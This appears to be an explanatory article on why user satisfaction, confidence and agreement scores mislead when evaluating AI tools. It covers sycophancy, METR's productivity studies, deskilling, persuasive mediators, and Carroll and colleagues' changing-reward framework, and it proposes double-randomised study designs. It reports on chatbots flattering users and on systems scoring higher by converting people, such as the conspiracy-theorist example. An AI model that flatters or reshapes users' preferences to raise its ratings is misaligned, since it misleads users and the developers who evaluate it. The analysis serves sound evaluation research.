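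| How the chatbot chose the numbers | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| at random, among sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | -56.8 points |
| to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | -20.6 points |
| to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| default behaviour, with no instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Ranking the chatbots by users' confidence almost reverses their ranking by how often users found the rule. Much of the lost confidence was deserved, since about 70% of people who saw random sets still failed to find the rule. The least secure result is the difference in discovery between people shown numbers that contradicted their guess and people shown numbers that fitted it, which could be due to chance (p = 0.143). People in the random group were the most likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared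 with 1.8% of those whose numbers fitted their guess).

The puzzle suits the theory unusually well because most people's first guess, such as "even numbers going up by two", is narrower than the real rule. More examples that fit that guess can never show that it is too narrow. Someone checking a rumour, by contrast, may have strong prior views, or sources that the assistant didn't choose.

### Where the sycophancy studies disagree

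Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the sycophantic chatbot, while Naveed and Fain found that neither of their sycophantic personas got better ratings than the default. Most of this difference is probably due to what each study compared its sycophantic chatbots with. In three sets of opinion questions, Naveed and Fain's default persona already chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral, so more sycophancy may do little to raise ratings. In both studies, ratings were lower when the chatbot disagreed with the user.

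The results on certainty are harder to reconcile. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy raised people's conviction that they had been right, and Batista and Griffiths cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in average confidence. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people's certainty about their own views stayed flat or fell slightly. Subject matter can't fully explain the difference, because Rathje and colleagues also used political conversations. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per persona and could have missed a moderate effect. It may also be easier to shift people's sense that they were right in a quarrel than their confidence in an opinion about plastic bans that they may have held for years.

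### Why two user-based metrics can't check each other

Confidence is a sound check on satisfaction if the two scores go wrong for unrelated reasons, but one flattering answer can raise both. If both rise after an update, the developer of the claim-checking assistant can't conclude from those scores alone that the update helped.

Let $Q$ be the quality of the assistant's verdicts, $S$ the degree to which it agrees with users, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ unrelated noise in the two scores. A simple model is

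$$\text{satisfaction}=Q+aS+e_1,\qquad \text{confidence}=Q+bS+e_2$$

Every term after $Q$ is error. If $a$ and $b$ are both positive, the errors tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of $ab\,\mathrm{Var}(S)$. Suppose $a$ is 4, $b$ is 6, and an update makes the assistant agree with users one unit more and changes nothing else. Satisfaction rises from 70 to 74 and confidence from 65 to 71. To the developer, the two scores seem to support each other, but both rose because of the same flattery.

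Asking more questions of the same kind and averaging the answers reduces unrelated noise but not the effect of the chatbot's agreement with the user, so the developer gets a more precise result that is still wrong. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, one change to the chatbot raised perceived quality, trust in its competence and morals, the intention to return and the user's sense of being right. Checking any one of these measures against the other four would have shown no conflict.

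The errors needn't always be shared. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, the persona affected satisfaction but had no detectable effect on average confidence, which would put $b$ near zero there. Confidence could still be a poor check, because it may not have followed quality either. A useful check has to be unaffected by agreement, as an answer key is.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Estimates of time saved, like ratings of confidence, depend on users' judgment, because users have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without the tool. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how well people do this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers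 listed tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers completed 246 tasks, mostly using the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. For a task that takes an hour without AI, this would mean expecting to need about 46 minutes with it, estimating afterwards that it had taken 48, and really taking about 71.

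Using AI did not create this mistake, because the programmers were already too optimistic before they began. So were outside experts, who predicted savings of 38% to 39%. In the trial, months of practice barely corrected the programmers' optimism. The programmers also logged their own time on each task, and these logs were evidently accurate enough for random assignment to reveal a slowdown. They went wrong when they had to compare working with and without AI themselves, as users must when a survey asks how much time a tool saves.

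Programmers appear to work faster with newer tools. In a follow-up published in February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals for the change in time include zero (-38% to +9% and -15% to +9%). METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

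If the follow-up is taken at face value, a programmer who answered "20% less time" in both periods would have been 39 points off in the first and about right in the second. The error would have almost disappeared as the tools improved, even though the answer stayed the same. Subtracting the 2025 error from later answers would therefore make a roughly correct estimate badly wrong.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about what they gained from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the median estimates of the increase were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected this gap because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time that the project doesn't need.

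Respondents to METR's survey put the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. They gave both figures at the same time, so the earlier one relies on memory, and someone impressed by today's tools may remember last year's as worse than they were. METR found that answers to its different questions were broadly consistent, but cautions that this can't show whether perceptions match reality. In the two cases where it could inspect the public work of someone claiming a gain of tenfold or more, it was confident that the claim was overstated.

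METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates, but says they may also have overcorrected or do different work from the other groups. If the first explanation is right, reading research about a tool, and not just using it, can change a user's estimate of its benefit.

A similar gap between belief and performance appears outside programming. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university in three waves over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Between the first and third waves, daily AI use rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, and perceived reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale. On four mathematical problems, accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest to 47.8% on the hardest. For the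 hardest problem, the share of people who believed their solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who had solved it.

This is weak evidence that AI use caused the overconfidence. The study had no comparison group, and the waves contained partly different people, so some of the rise in perceived reliability may reflect who answered. The accuracy figures compare easy problems with hard ones, and don't show anyone's skill declining over time. The size of the 34.6-point gap is also uncertain, because only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem rated whether its solution was correct, while accuracy was based on all the answers submitted. Still, an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, cited in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026), had a compatible result. Language models improved people's performance but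 left them overconfident about their accuracy.

### When the unaided baseline moves

When developers subtract users' score without the tool (the unaided baseline) from their score with it, lost skill makes the tool look better.

Suppose users of the claim-checking assistant judge 80% of claims correctly with it in both March and September, but their accuracy without it falls from 70% to 62% over the same period.

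| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the assistant | 80 | 80 |
| Score without it | 70 | 62 |
| Benefit against the current baseline | 10 | 18 |
| Benefit against the March baseline | 10 | 10 |

The measured benefit has nearly doubled, although the assistant is no better. Keeping the March baseline removes the false gain but hides the drop in users' unaided accuracy, which matters whenever they have to work without the assistant. If they use it for a share $s$ of the claims they meet, their overall accuracy in September is $80s+62(1-s)$ percent. That exceeds the 70% they got alone in March only if $s$ is above about 44%. Someone who uses the assistant for a third of claims now gets 68% right overall, less than the 70% they got before relying on it.

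The same subtraction penalises a tool that teaches. If unaided accuracy had risen from 70% to 78%, the measured benefit would have shrunk from 10 points to 2, and the developer might have cancelled a product that had made its users more accurate on their own.

A lower unaided score doesn't prove users lost skill, either. September's claims may have been harder, in which case an unchanged 80% with the assistant would mean the assistant had improved. People may also put less effort into working alone once they are used to having help. In its follow-up, METR found that some programmers were less likely to finish a task when they had to work without AI.

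It is still uncertain how often users' baseline performance falls in practice, and the claim-checking studies by Rani and colleagues and by Churina and colleagues don't settle the question. De Jong points out that most research on AI-assisted decisions measures people within a single session, which can't reveal a lasting change in skill. Longer studies have mostly examined whether people trust and rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still do the work alone. A doctor who reviews AI-suggested diagnoses may perform well every day without anyone learning how well they would diagnose unassisted. De Jong also cites a literature review that raises concerns about deskilling across several medical specialities.

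The baseline may also change differently for different users of the same product. In Riedl and Bogert's study of chess players, as summarised by de Jong, players improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to use AI feedback. The average unaided score could therefore be 70 in both months even if some users had learned a great deal and others had forgotten as much.

### Agreement as a score

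The developer could also count how often users agree with the assistant's verdicts. The count goes up if the verdicts become more accurate and users recognise it. It also goes up if the assistant changes its verdicts to match what users already believe, which is sycophancy, or if it persuades users to accept its verdicts.

Persuasion matters especially for tools that try to bring people together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested one, an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). It writes statements meant to express a group's common position. Participants endorsed its statements, and their own views also moved. The high endorsement therefore came partly from people whose views the process had changed.

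In a hypothetical group of five people, support for a proposal is 20, 30, 50, 70 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. A mediator writes a statement at 50 on the same scale. Agreement, measured as 100 minus the average distance between people's positions and the statement, is 80. After discussion, the five people have moved to 35, 40, 50, 60 and 65, and agreement with the same statement is 90.

Another mediator writes a statement at 70, which favours one side. Agreement starts at only 76, but the statement is persuasive, and the five end up at 60, 62, 66, 70 and 74, which raises agreement to 95. The slanted statement is therefore better than the balanced one when judged by people's final positions, but worse when judged by their original ones.

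A rise in agreement shows that the group can now accept one text, which may be what a committee needs to reach a decision. It can't show that the text captured what members originally thought, that their new views are better founded, or that they wouldn't have converged by talking without an AI. A change in views isn't a fault in itself, because deliberation is supposed to let people change their minds when they hear good reasons.

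It is therefore useful to know who moved. De Jong cites the mediation experiment as a sign that language models can help people find common ground. He also cites a 2025 experiment on online discussion when warning that, in groups, the models' persuasiveness may amplify majority views and increase conformity. In the example with the slanted statement, the person who began at 20 moved 40 points and the person who began at 80 moved only 6. With the balanced statement, both moved 15. Reporting how far each member moved, alongside the final agreement, would show this difference.

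## Deciding whose standards the score should use

Ratings of the claim-checking assistant, like agreement with the two mediators' statements, can depend on whether people judge by their earlier or later views. Suppose users judge its verdicts only on sourcing and brevity, and the assistant scores 50 out of 100 for sourcing and 90 for brevity in both March and September. In March, users give the two qualities equal weight, so they rate it 70. Six months of two-line verdicts lower the weight they give sourcing to three-eighths, so in September they rate the same verdicts 75.

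Other judges would weight the criteria differently. A year later, after repeating a few badly sourced claims in public, the same users might put five-eighths of the weight on sourcing. Similar people who never used the assistant might already put six-eighths on it by September, because they are used to seeing links in rival products. The developer is also considering a redesign with longer verdicts and full source lists, which would score 82 for sourcing and 50 for brevity.

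| Whose standards | Weight on sourcing | Current assistant | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in March | 4/8 | 70 | 66 |
| Users in September | 3/8 | 75 | 62 |
| The same users a year later | 5/8 | 65 | 70 |
| Similar people without the assistant, in September | 6/8 | 60 | 74 |

The current assistant scores higher by the standards its users have held so far, but the redesign scores higher by the standards they will hold in a year or would hold now if they had never used the assistant. A larger survey wouldn't settle which standards to use, because each number in the table is already accurate for the standards behind it.

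If both groups began at four-eighths, the weight on sourcing fell by one-eighth among users and rose by two-eighths among everyone else. The induced shift, the difference between how users changed with the tool and how they would have changed without it, is therefore a drop of three-eighths. This is three times the one-eighth drop a developer would see by following only users.

### A reward function that changes with the person

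Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts in steps. At each step $t$, the system takes an action $a_t$, the world moves from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ with a probability that depends on $s_t$ and $a_t$, and a fixed reward function assigns the step a number.

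Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates a step, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A single transition function, $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$, governs both the world and the person, so an action can change either. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, so the same step can receive different rewards in different cognitive states.

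A rule for choosing actions is a policy, written $\pi$. Carroll and colleagues call a process *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Write $V_\theta(\pi)$ for the total reward that $\pi$ can be expected to earn over the whole run when $R_\theta$ judges every step. The process is ambiguous if no single $\pi$ satisfies

$$V_\theta(\pi)\ge V_\theta(\pi')\quad\text{for every other policy }\pi'\text{ and every }\theta\in\Theta$$

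where $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can reach. The developer's choice between the assistant and the redesign is ambiguous in much the same way, because neither version wins in every row of the table.

In their main example, an AI system can do one of two things at each of five steps. It can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Bob starts in his natural state, in which he values a step with conspiracy theories at −100 and a step without them at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he would value them at +100 and −100.

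| Standards applied | Conspiracy content at every step | Nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original standards | 5 × (−100) = −500 | 5 × 10 = +50 |
| Those he holds at each moment | −100 + 4 × 100 = +300 | 5 × 10 = +50 |
| Those he holds at the end | 5 × 100 = +500 | 5 × 10 = +50 |
| Those he would have held without the system | 5 × (−100) = −500 | 5 × 10 = +50 |

If each step is scored by the standards Bob holds at that step, turning him into a conspiracy theorist scores higher than doing nothing from the third step on, when the totals are +100 and +30. His average rating also rises with the length of the trial, from 60 per step over five steps to 90 over twenty. A developer who ran a longer study to get a more reliable average would therefore be giving more weight to the converted Bob's ratings.

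Carroll and colleagues argue that a single reward function that takes Bob's cognitive state as an input doesn't avoid the choice of standards. It either amounts to using his standards at each moment or leaves open which of his cognitive states should be used to judge a given step.

### Eight ways to choose the standards

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system. The last column lists each objective's counterpart in measurement.

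| Objective | What it rewards | How it fails | Nearest way of scoring a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | each step, by the standards held at that step | it pays to turn people into ones who are easier to please | averaging ratings given during use |
| Final reward | every step, by the standards held at the end | earlier objections count for nothing, so changing people pays even in a single step | asking current users to look back |
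| Initial reward | every step, by the standards held at the start | it can lock people into their old standards, or lead them to a life they come to hate | applying criteria that users set before they began |
| Natural shifts reward | each step, by the standards people would have held by then without the system | it gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still cause harm | asking comparable people who never had the tool |
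| Constrained real-time reward | momentary satisfaction, provided that standards evolve as they would have anyway | often little is allowed except doing nothing | counting ratings only where users changed no differently from non-users |
| Myopic reward | the next step alone, by current standards | it permits clickbait and rules out help that needs planning | a thumbs-up on each answer |
| Privileged reward | every step, by one set of standards chosen as correct | someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change people away from it | an expert panel |
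| ParetoUD | doing at least as well as inaction by every reachable standard, with no further gain that costs nothing by any of them | often only inaction qualifies | claiming an improvement only when all the standards agree |

Scoring by people's initial standards isn't always safe, even though a system can't raise its score by changing people's views. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. An assistant that serves his initial standards pushes him into poetry, and he comes to dislike the life and rates each further step at −10. The natural shifts objective gives the same result, because without the assistant Derek would have kept his ambition.

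Shortening the system's horizon doesn't remove the problem either. A recommender that optimizes only for the next step will serve clickbait to a user who still trusts it, because the user's disillusionment comes later. A longer horizon includes that effect, but it also gives the system time to benefit from converting someone like Bob.

Several of these objectives are already in use. Recommender systems that learn by maximising clicks over time come closest to real-time reward. Chatbots trained on people's comparisons of finished answers come close to final reward, since people judge the answers after any persuasion has occurred.

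Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing unwanted influence or are so cautious that they often recommend doing nothing. The examples are tiny and the researchers chose the numbers themselves, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. These problems arise even though the examples assume that the designer knows every reward function a person could have and how actions change them.

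### Choosing actions and reporting scores

Much of this conclusion does not apply to someone who only reports a score. Scoring Bob's feed at −500 by his original standards does not lock him in, because lock-in requires a system that acts to keep people as they are. Caution is also less of a drawback. A system is useless when ParetoUD permits only inaction, but a developer who finds that no version wins by every standard has still learned something true. A report can also include four numbers, whereas a system has to take a single action at each step.

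The choice of standard doesn't affect whether the assistant appears to have improved between March and September, as long as the developer uses the same standard for both months. Its verdicts have not changed, so they score 70 in both months by March standards and 75 in both by September standards. The false improvement from 70 to 75 appears only when each month's verdicts are judged by that month's standards, as in an ordinary monthly survey. But if the verdicts had become longer and better sourced, the developer would again have to choose among the four rows.

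Carroll and colleagues' argument that the mathematics can't identify the right standard does apply here. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer must decide whether to nudge her to exercise. She rates a nudge at −100 while she is tired. Once she is energised, she rates it at +100, even for times when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people who would side with the original Bob would side with the changed Diana. A panel of Bobs and a panel of Dianas would give identical ratings, so the reason for treating them differently has to come from outside the ratings.

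Adding up ratings from different times also assumes that a point is worth the same each time. Bob's total of +300 treats a point from the sceptic as equal to a point from the conspiracy theorist. If the sceptic could enlarge his −100 to outweigh all the later pleasure, the conspiracy theorist could enlarge his +100 in reply, and this could go on forever. Similarly, the average of a 70 from March and a 75 from September means little unless a point was worth the same in both months.

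The difference between acting and reporting disappears once someone acts on the score. If a developer releases whichever version scores higher, the score becomes an objective, and a system can gain by exploiting the standard it uses.

### What users want their standards to become

One way to choose among the judges is to ask the users. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give the example of a guilty pleasure, a film that someone enjoys but wishes they didn't. Similarly, a user of the claim-checking assistant may enjoy two-line verdicts but wish they had more patience for sources. The developer could ask users in March how much they would like to care about sourcing by September. If they answered five-eighths, the developer would score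 the September verdicts at 65.

Using non-users as the reference has a weakness. Ashton and Franklin object to methods that treat any departure from a person's natural course as suspect, because people often welcome being changed by what they watch or read. The induced shift of three-eighths measures how much the assistant changed its users, but not whether they wanted to be changed.

Users' consent might settle that question. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell people how an item is likely to change their preferences and ask before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers. They also note that a system could get around this by changing users' meta-preferences first and then asking for consent. They regard meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish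 to be healthy. They leave open how easily an AI system could shift meta-preferences.

The developer can limit the problem by asking people about their standards before they use the assistant. But new users may not know enough to answer well. Someone who has never compared good and bad sourcing may see no reason to care more about sourcing, yet later be glad that they do.

Meta-preferences don't automatically outrank other preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, say that a weak wish to be different shouldn't override a strong ordinary preference. They also question the common advice to serve the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and had time to reflect. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, so choosing to trust calm reflection is itself a meta-preference.

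Another approach is to examine how the standards changed. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and point out that people also have preferences about how they change. Most people approve of changing through learning and disapprove of changing through addiction. Franklin and colleagues cite one account on which influence is manipulative when it bypasses a person's capacity for reflective choice, and another on which subliminal influence is wrong because people can't understand why they have the preferences it gives them. Ashton and Franklin add that people can be manipulated even when they know how it is being done, so disclosure alone doesn't make a change legitimate.

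In the assistant's case, this would let the developer apply different standards to two kinds of user who might both give a 75. The developer could use September standards for users who stopped opening sources after checking many and finding that they rarely changed the verdict. It would keep March standards for users who care less about sources only because the assistant never showed them one.

It is hard to tell from users' ratings alone which changes in their judgment a score should respect. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the questions in every session. The 404 people who validly completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the same question about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. No AI tool was involved, so people's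 answers change somewhat even without one. Many participants also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been working out what mattered to them, which a score should respect, or they may have been tired, which it should ignore. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and also need people's reasons.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) use meta-preferences to limit what a system may do while trying to improve someone's well-being. They consider ParetoUD too conservative, since influence on preferences is unavoidable and can be good. One of their limits, inner coherence, caps how much conflict the system may create among a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Another, reflective endorsement, caps how much the person may, at the end, regret the whole course of events.

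Bob's conversion would pass a test of reflective endorsement alone, because by the time he looks back he is a conspiracy theorist and regrets nothing. Kanwal and Tran also want changes in preference to rest on sound beliefs and to stay within limits that guard against manipulation, which might rule out his conversion. But someone still has to put a number on each limit by deciding how much conflict or regret is tolerable. Their framework makes that decision explicit but leaves it open.

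A developer who can't defend a single standard can report several side by side. If every row ranked the redesign higher, the choice of standard wouldn't matter. When the rows disagree, the developer has to give a reason for the decision, for example that current users prefer the existing design even though newcomers would probably prefer the redesign. The developer should name the main standard before seeing the results, or it will tend to publish the 75. The non-users' row becomes harder to fill as a product spreads, because people who have never opened the assistant may still pick up new expectations from friends who use it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models changing preferences across whole populations and the social ties within them.

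### Whether users have standards to measure

All these proposals assume that people have standards that a survey can find. Psychologists have long argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. If users construct their ratings in the same way, they may have had no standard in March for the developer to preserve.

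A recent experiment makes the objection harder to dismiss. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare 20 pairs of AI answers each. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked why it was better. People didn't object to 91% of the 200 swaps, an effect known as choice blindness. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer's name, "morning star", comes from the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

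This is a serious problem for anyone who asks users to explain their ratings, as Keswani and colleagues recommend. It also suggests that users asked in September whether their standards have changed could honestly say no even if they have. The developer should therefore record users' standards in March.

But people can miss a swap and still have had a preference. Wu also checked which answer each explanation described. In 34.5% of swaps, the explanation matched the answer the person had originally chosen, and in 21% it matched the substitute. The rest were too vague to trace or came from people who had noticed the swap. Of the traceable explanations, 62% fitted the original choice. This is modest evidence, since people may have remembered the text without still preferring it, and language models did most of the classification. The swaps were also easy to miss, because the page showed one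 answer at a time and participants had no stake in the topics.

People answer more consistently when they care about a question or find it easy. Even at the least stable end of the range Keswani and colleagues report, people gave their usual answer to a repeated question about four times in five. Comparing users with non-users can also reveal an effect of the assistant even when the question strongly shapes the answers, provided the developer asks both groups the same question in the same format, so that the wording influences both. The 11-point gap that Kirk and colleagues found between randomly assigned groups in the first session would be hard to explain if the question alone determined the ratings.

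The objection does limit how precisely anyone can describe users' standards. A weight of four-eighths on sourcing depends on the question used to measure it, and another question might produce five-eighths. A developer who changes the wording between March and September can't separate the effect of the new wording from drift in users' standards. Asking some questions twice in the same month shows how much answers vary for no lasting reason, and a shift no larger than that isn't evidence of new standards.

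### Standards and factual beliefs

Judges may disagree partly about facts, and on those it is much easier to choose whose judgment to use. Suppose users believe 100 verdicts are all correct and rate them 75 on average, but 20 are wrong. When the users learn which ones are wrong, they cut their ratings of those 20 from 75 to 20 and leave the others alone. The average falls to 64. Their standards haven't changed, so 11 of the original 75 points came from false beliefs.

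An informed user clearly has a better claim to judge than a misinformed one. Carroll and colleagues mention the option of having the designer evaluate each step as the person would with correct beliefs. Kanwal and Tran's model uses separate variables for beliefs and preferences. Both approaches would stop a system from earning a higher score by deceiving people.

The distinction also separates Bob's case from Diana's. Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy content probably depends on believing that the conspiracies are real, and would fade if he learned that they weren't. The energised Diana need not be wrong about anything, since she knows that her tired self will resent the nudge and wants it anyway. Facts can therefore be a reason to discount the converted Bob's judgment, unless he simply enjoys conspiracy theories as stories, but they are no reason to prefer one Diana's judgment to the other's.

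Carroll and colleagues warn that beliefs, moods and preferences are hard to separate in practice. A user may put little weight on sourcing because they like short answers, or because they think the assistant is never wrong. The developer can test this by telling users that one verdict in five is mistaken and asking again. If the weight on sourcing returns to four-eighths, the assistant had changed what users believed, and the September score of 75 rested on a mistake. If it stays at three-eighths, users know the risk and still prefer brevity, and no fact about the verdicts can show that their preferences in March were better.

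## Designing a study that separates better tools from changed users

A developer who has chosen a standard still needs ratings from people who hold it, and the two usual ways of collecting ratings often fail to provide them. A before-and-after dashboard plots the average score month by month, so it mixes changes in the tool with changes in its users, who have grown used to the new version by the time they rate it. An A/B test gives two versions to random groups over the same days. This compares the versions fairly, but the test usually ends while participants still hold the standards they formed on the old version.

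Running the A/B test for several months creates a different problem, because each group grows used to the version it rates. Both groups have seen the same news and rival products, which is an advantage over the dashboard. But as with the dashboard, a difference in ratings could come from the tool or from changes in the people judging it.

### Randomising twice

The developer can separate the effect of a better tool from the effect of changed users by randomising twice, first which version people use for a month and then which version they score. Suppose the next version of the claim-checking assistant adds a link to each source. The developer randomly gives half the participants the old version and the rest the new one. After a month, the developer randomly splits each half again, so that some people score the version they have been using and others score the other version.

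| Version used for a month | Average score for the old version | Average score for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 70 | 74 |
| New | 64 | 75 |

Each row compares two tools using the same kind of judge, and each column compares two kinds of judge on the same tool. People used to the old version prefer the new one by 4 points. People used to the new version prefer it by 11 points, mostly because they now think less of verdicts without links and so rate the unchanged old version 6 points lower.

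If everyone used the old version in March and the new one by September, the dashboard would show a rise from 70 to 75. A short A/B test would show the 4-point gain in the top row. Neither would show the 6-point drop in the old version's score, because nobody accustomed to the new version goes back to score the old one.

### Two ways to split the same five points

The dashboard's 5 points combine a change of tool with a change of judges, and the table allows two ways of separating them. Write $Y_{h,v}$ for the score that users with history $h$ give to version $v$, with $O$ for old and $N$ for new. Changing the tool first gives

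$$Y_{N,N}-Y_{O,O}=(Y_{O,N}-Y_{O,O})+(Y_{N,N}-Y_{O,N})=4+1$$

Changing the judges first gives

$$Y_{N,N}-Y_{O,O}=(Y_{N,O}-Y_{O,O})+(Y_{N,N}-Y_{N,O})=-6+11$$

On the first calculation, the tool contributed 4 points and the users 1. On the second, the tool contributed 11 and the users took away 6. Both are correct, and they differ by the interaction, which is the extra gain that appears only when the tool and the judges both change:

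$$Y_{N,N}-Y_{O,N}-Y_{N,O}+Y_{O,O}=75-74-64+70=7$$

The same problem arises when a rectangle grows in both directions. If a 10-by-10 square becomes 12 by 13, the extra width adds 20 units of area, the extra length adds 30, and a corner of 6 units exists only because both sides grew, so it can't be attributed to either side alone. The developer could split the 7 points evenly, crediting the tool with 7.5 and the users with −2.5, but that split would be a convention, and publishing all four scores is more informative.

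A developer who only needs to choose a version to release may not need to split the 5 points, since both groups prefer the new version. If the groups preferred different versions, the developer would again have to decide whose standards to use.

The table compares the effects of two versions on their users, so it can't show how either version changed people relative to having no assistant. Measuring that change requires another randomly assigned group, who go without the assistant for the month and then score one of the versions.

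### Running the experiment

Both versions have to stay unchanged for the month, which is hard to do. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists bug fixes, recruitment and retention among the main obstacles to long studies. If a bug needs fixing, the developer should fix it in both versions on the same day.

Before the month begins, everyone should rate the same few verdicts, so that the developer can check that the groups started out alike and later see which people dropped out. At the end, everyone should check the same claims without being told which version they have. Each person should score only one version, because seeing the two side by side would draw attention to the missing links. The developer should also analyse people in their assigned groups, even if they switched versions, because dropping the switchers would leave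 groups that are no longer random.

Scores in the final session depend on users' familiarity with the version they are scoring as well as their standards. Someone used to the old version may not know how to get the best out of the new one, or may enjoy its novelty. Having people score prewritten verdicts removes differences in how well they phrase their claims. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the warm chatbots' first-session lead faded, which suggests that a few practice sessions would reduce the effect of novelty. But each session also gives the unfamiliar version time to change the people judging it.

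The experiment needs a fairly large sample. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 390 people per cell, or nearly 1,600 across all four cells, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two cells at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take twice as many people, because its estimate includes the noise from four cells rather than two.

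### How Google measured users learning to ignore ads

Google's search advertising team faced a similar problem. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which researchers call *ads blindness*. Good ads can have the opposite effect, called *ads sightedness*. A change that increases clicks this week may therefore make users less willing to click three months later.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why a long A/B test could not measure this learning reliably. Changing how many ads appear has an immediate effect on clicks, and that effect varies with the season and with other updates to the system. The effect of users' learning is often much smaller, so even slight variation in the immediate effect can hide it. The team found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with a statistical model, so they changed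 the experiment instead.

Google compared users who had different histories but were now seeing the same system. It randomly assigned cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a browser, to two groups. One group saw the existing system, A, and the other saw a changed system, B, usually for about three months. Then both groups saw A. Any difference in clicks during this *post-period* had to come from what people had seen before, because both groups were now seeing the same system. Google also made a similar comparison before the experiment to check that the groups started out alike.

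The post-period gives no results until the experiment is over, so the team added another group that also saw B. They redrew this group at random every day from a large pool of cookies that otherwise saw A. On any given day, the redrawn group and the long-term B group saw the same system, but only the long-term group had much experience with it. The difference in clicks between the two groups showed how much users had changed by that day.

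In terms of the assistant's table, the post-period compares the two kinds of judge on the old version and would show a 6-point drop. The daily comparison, which uses the new version, would show a 1-point rise. A developer who ran only the daily comparison might conclude that users had barely changed.

In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Exponential curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten cases reasonably well. Whether willingness to click rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads users had already seen or clicked, as measured by the ads' relevance and the pages they led to.

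The results led Google to change its ad auction in 2011 to account for an ad's long-term effect on users. They also led it to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business. A short A/B test might have favoured showing more ads.

This is the company's own account. Each study took about three months, so the team had few results from which to build a predictive model. They also found changes to the page's design much harder to understand than changes to the ads. People who delete their cookies drop out of the study, and those who remain may be unusual. The team thinks this probably doesn't explain the results, because ad quality predicted the changes in users and stronger treatments had larger effects. A service with user accounts can follow people more reliably. *Measuring Long-term Impact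 of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments designed to study how LinkedIn members respond to ads over time.

### Staggered starts

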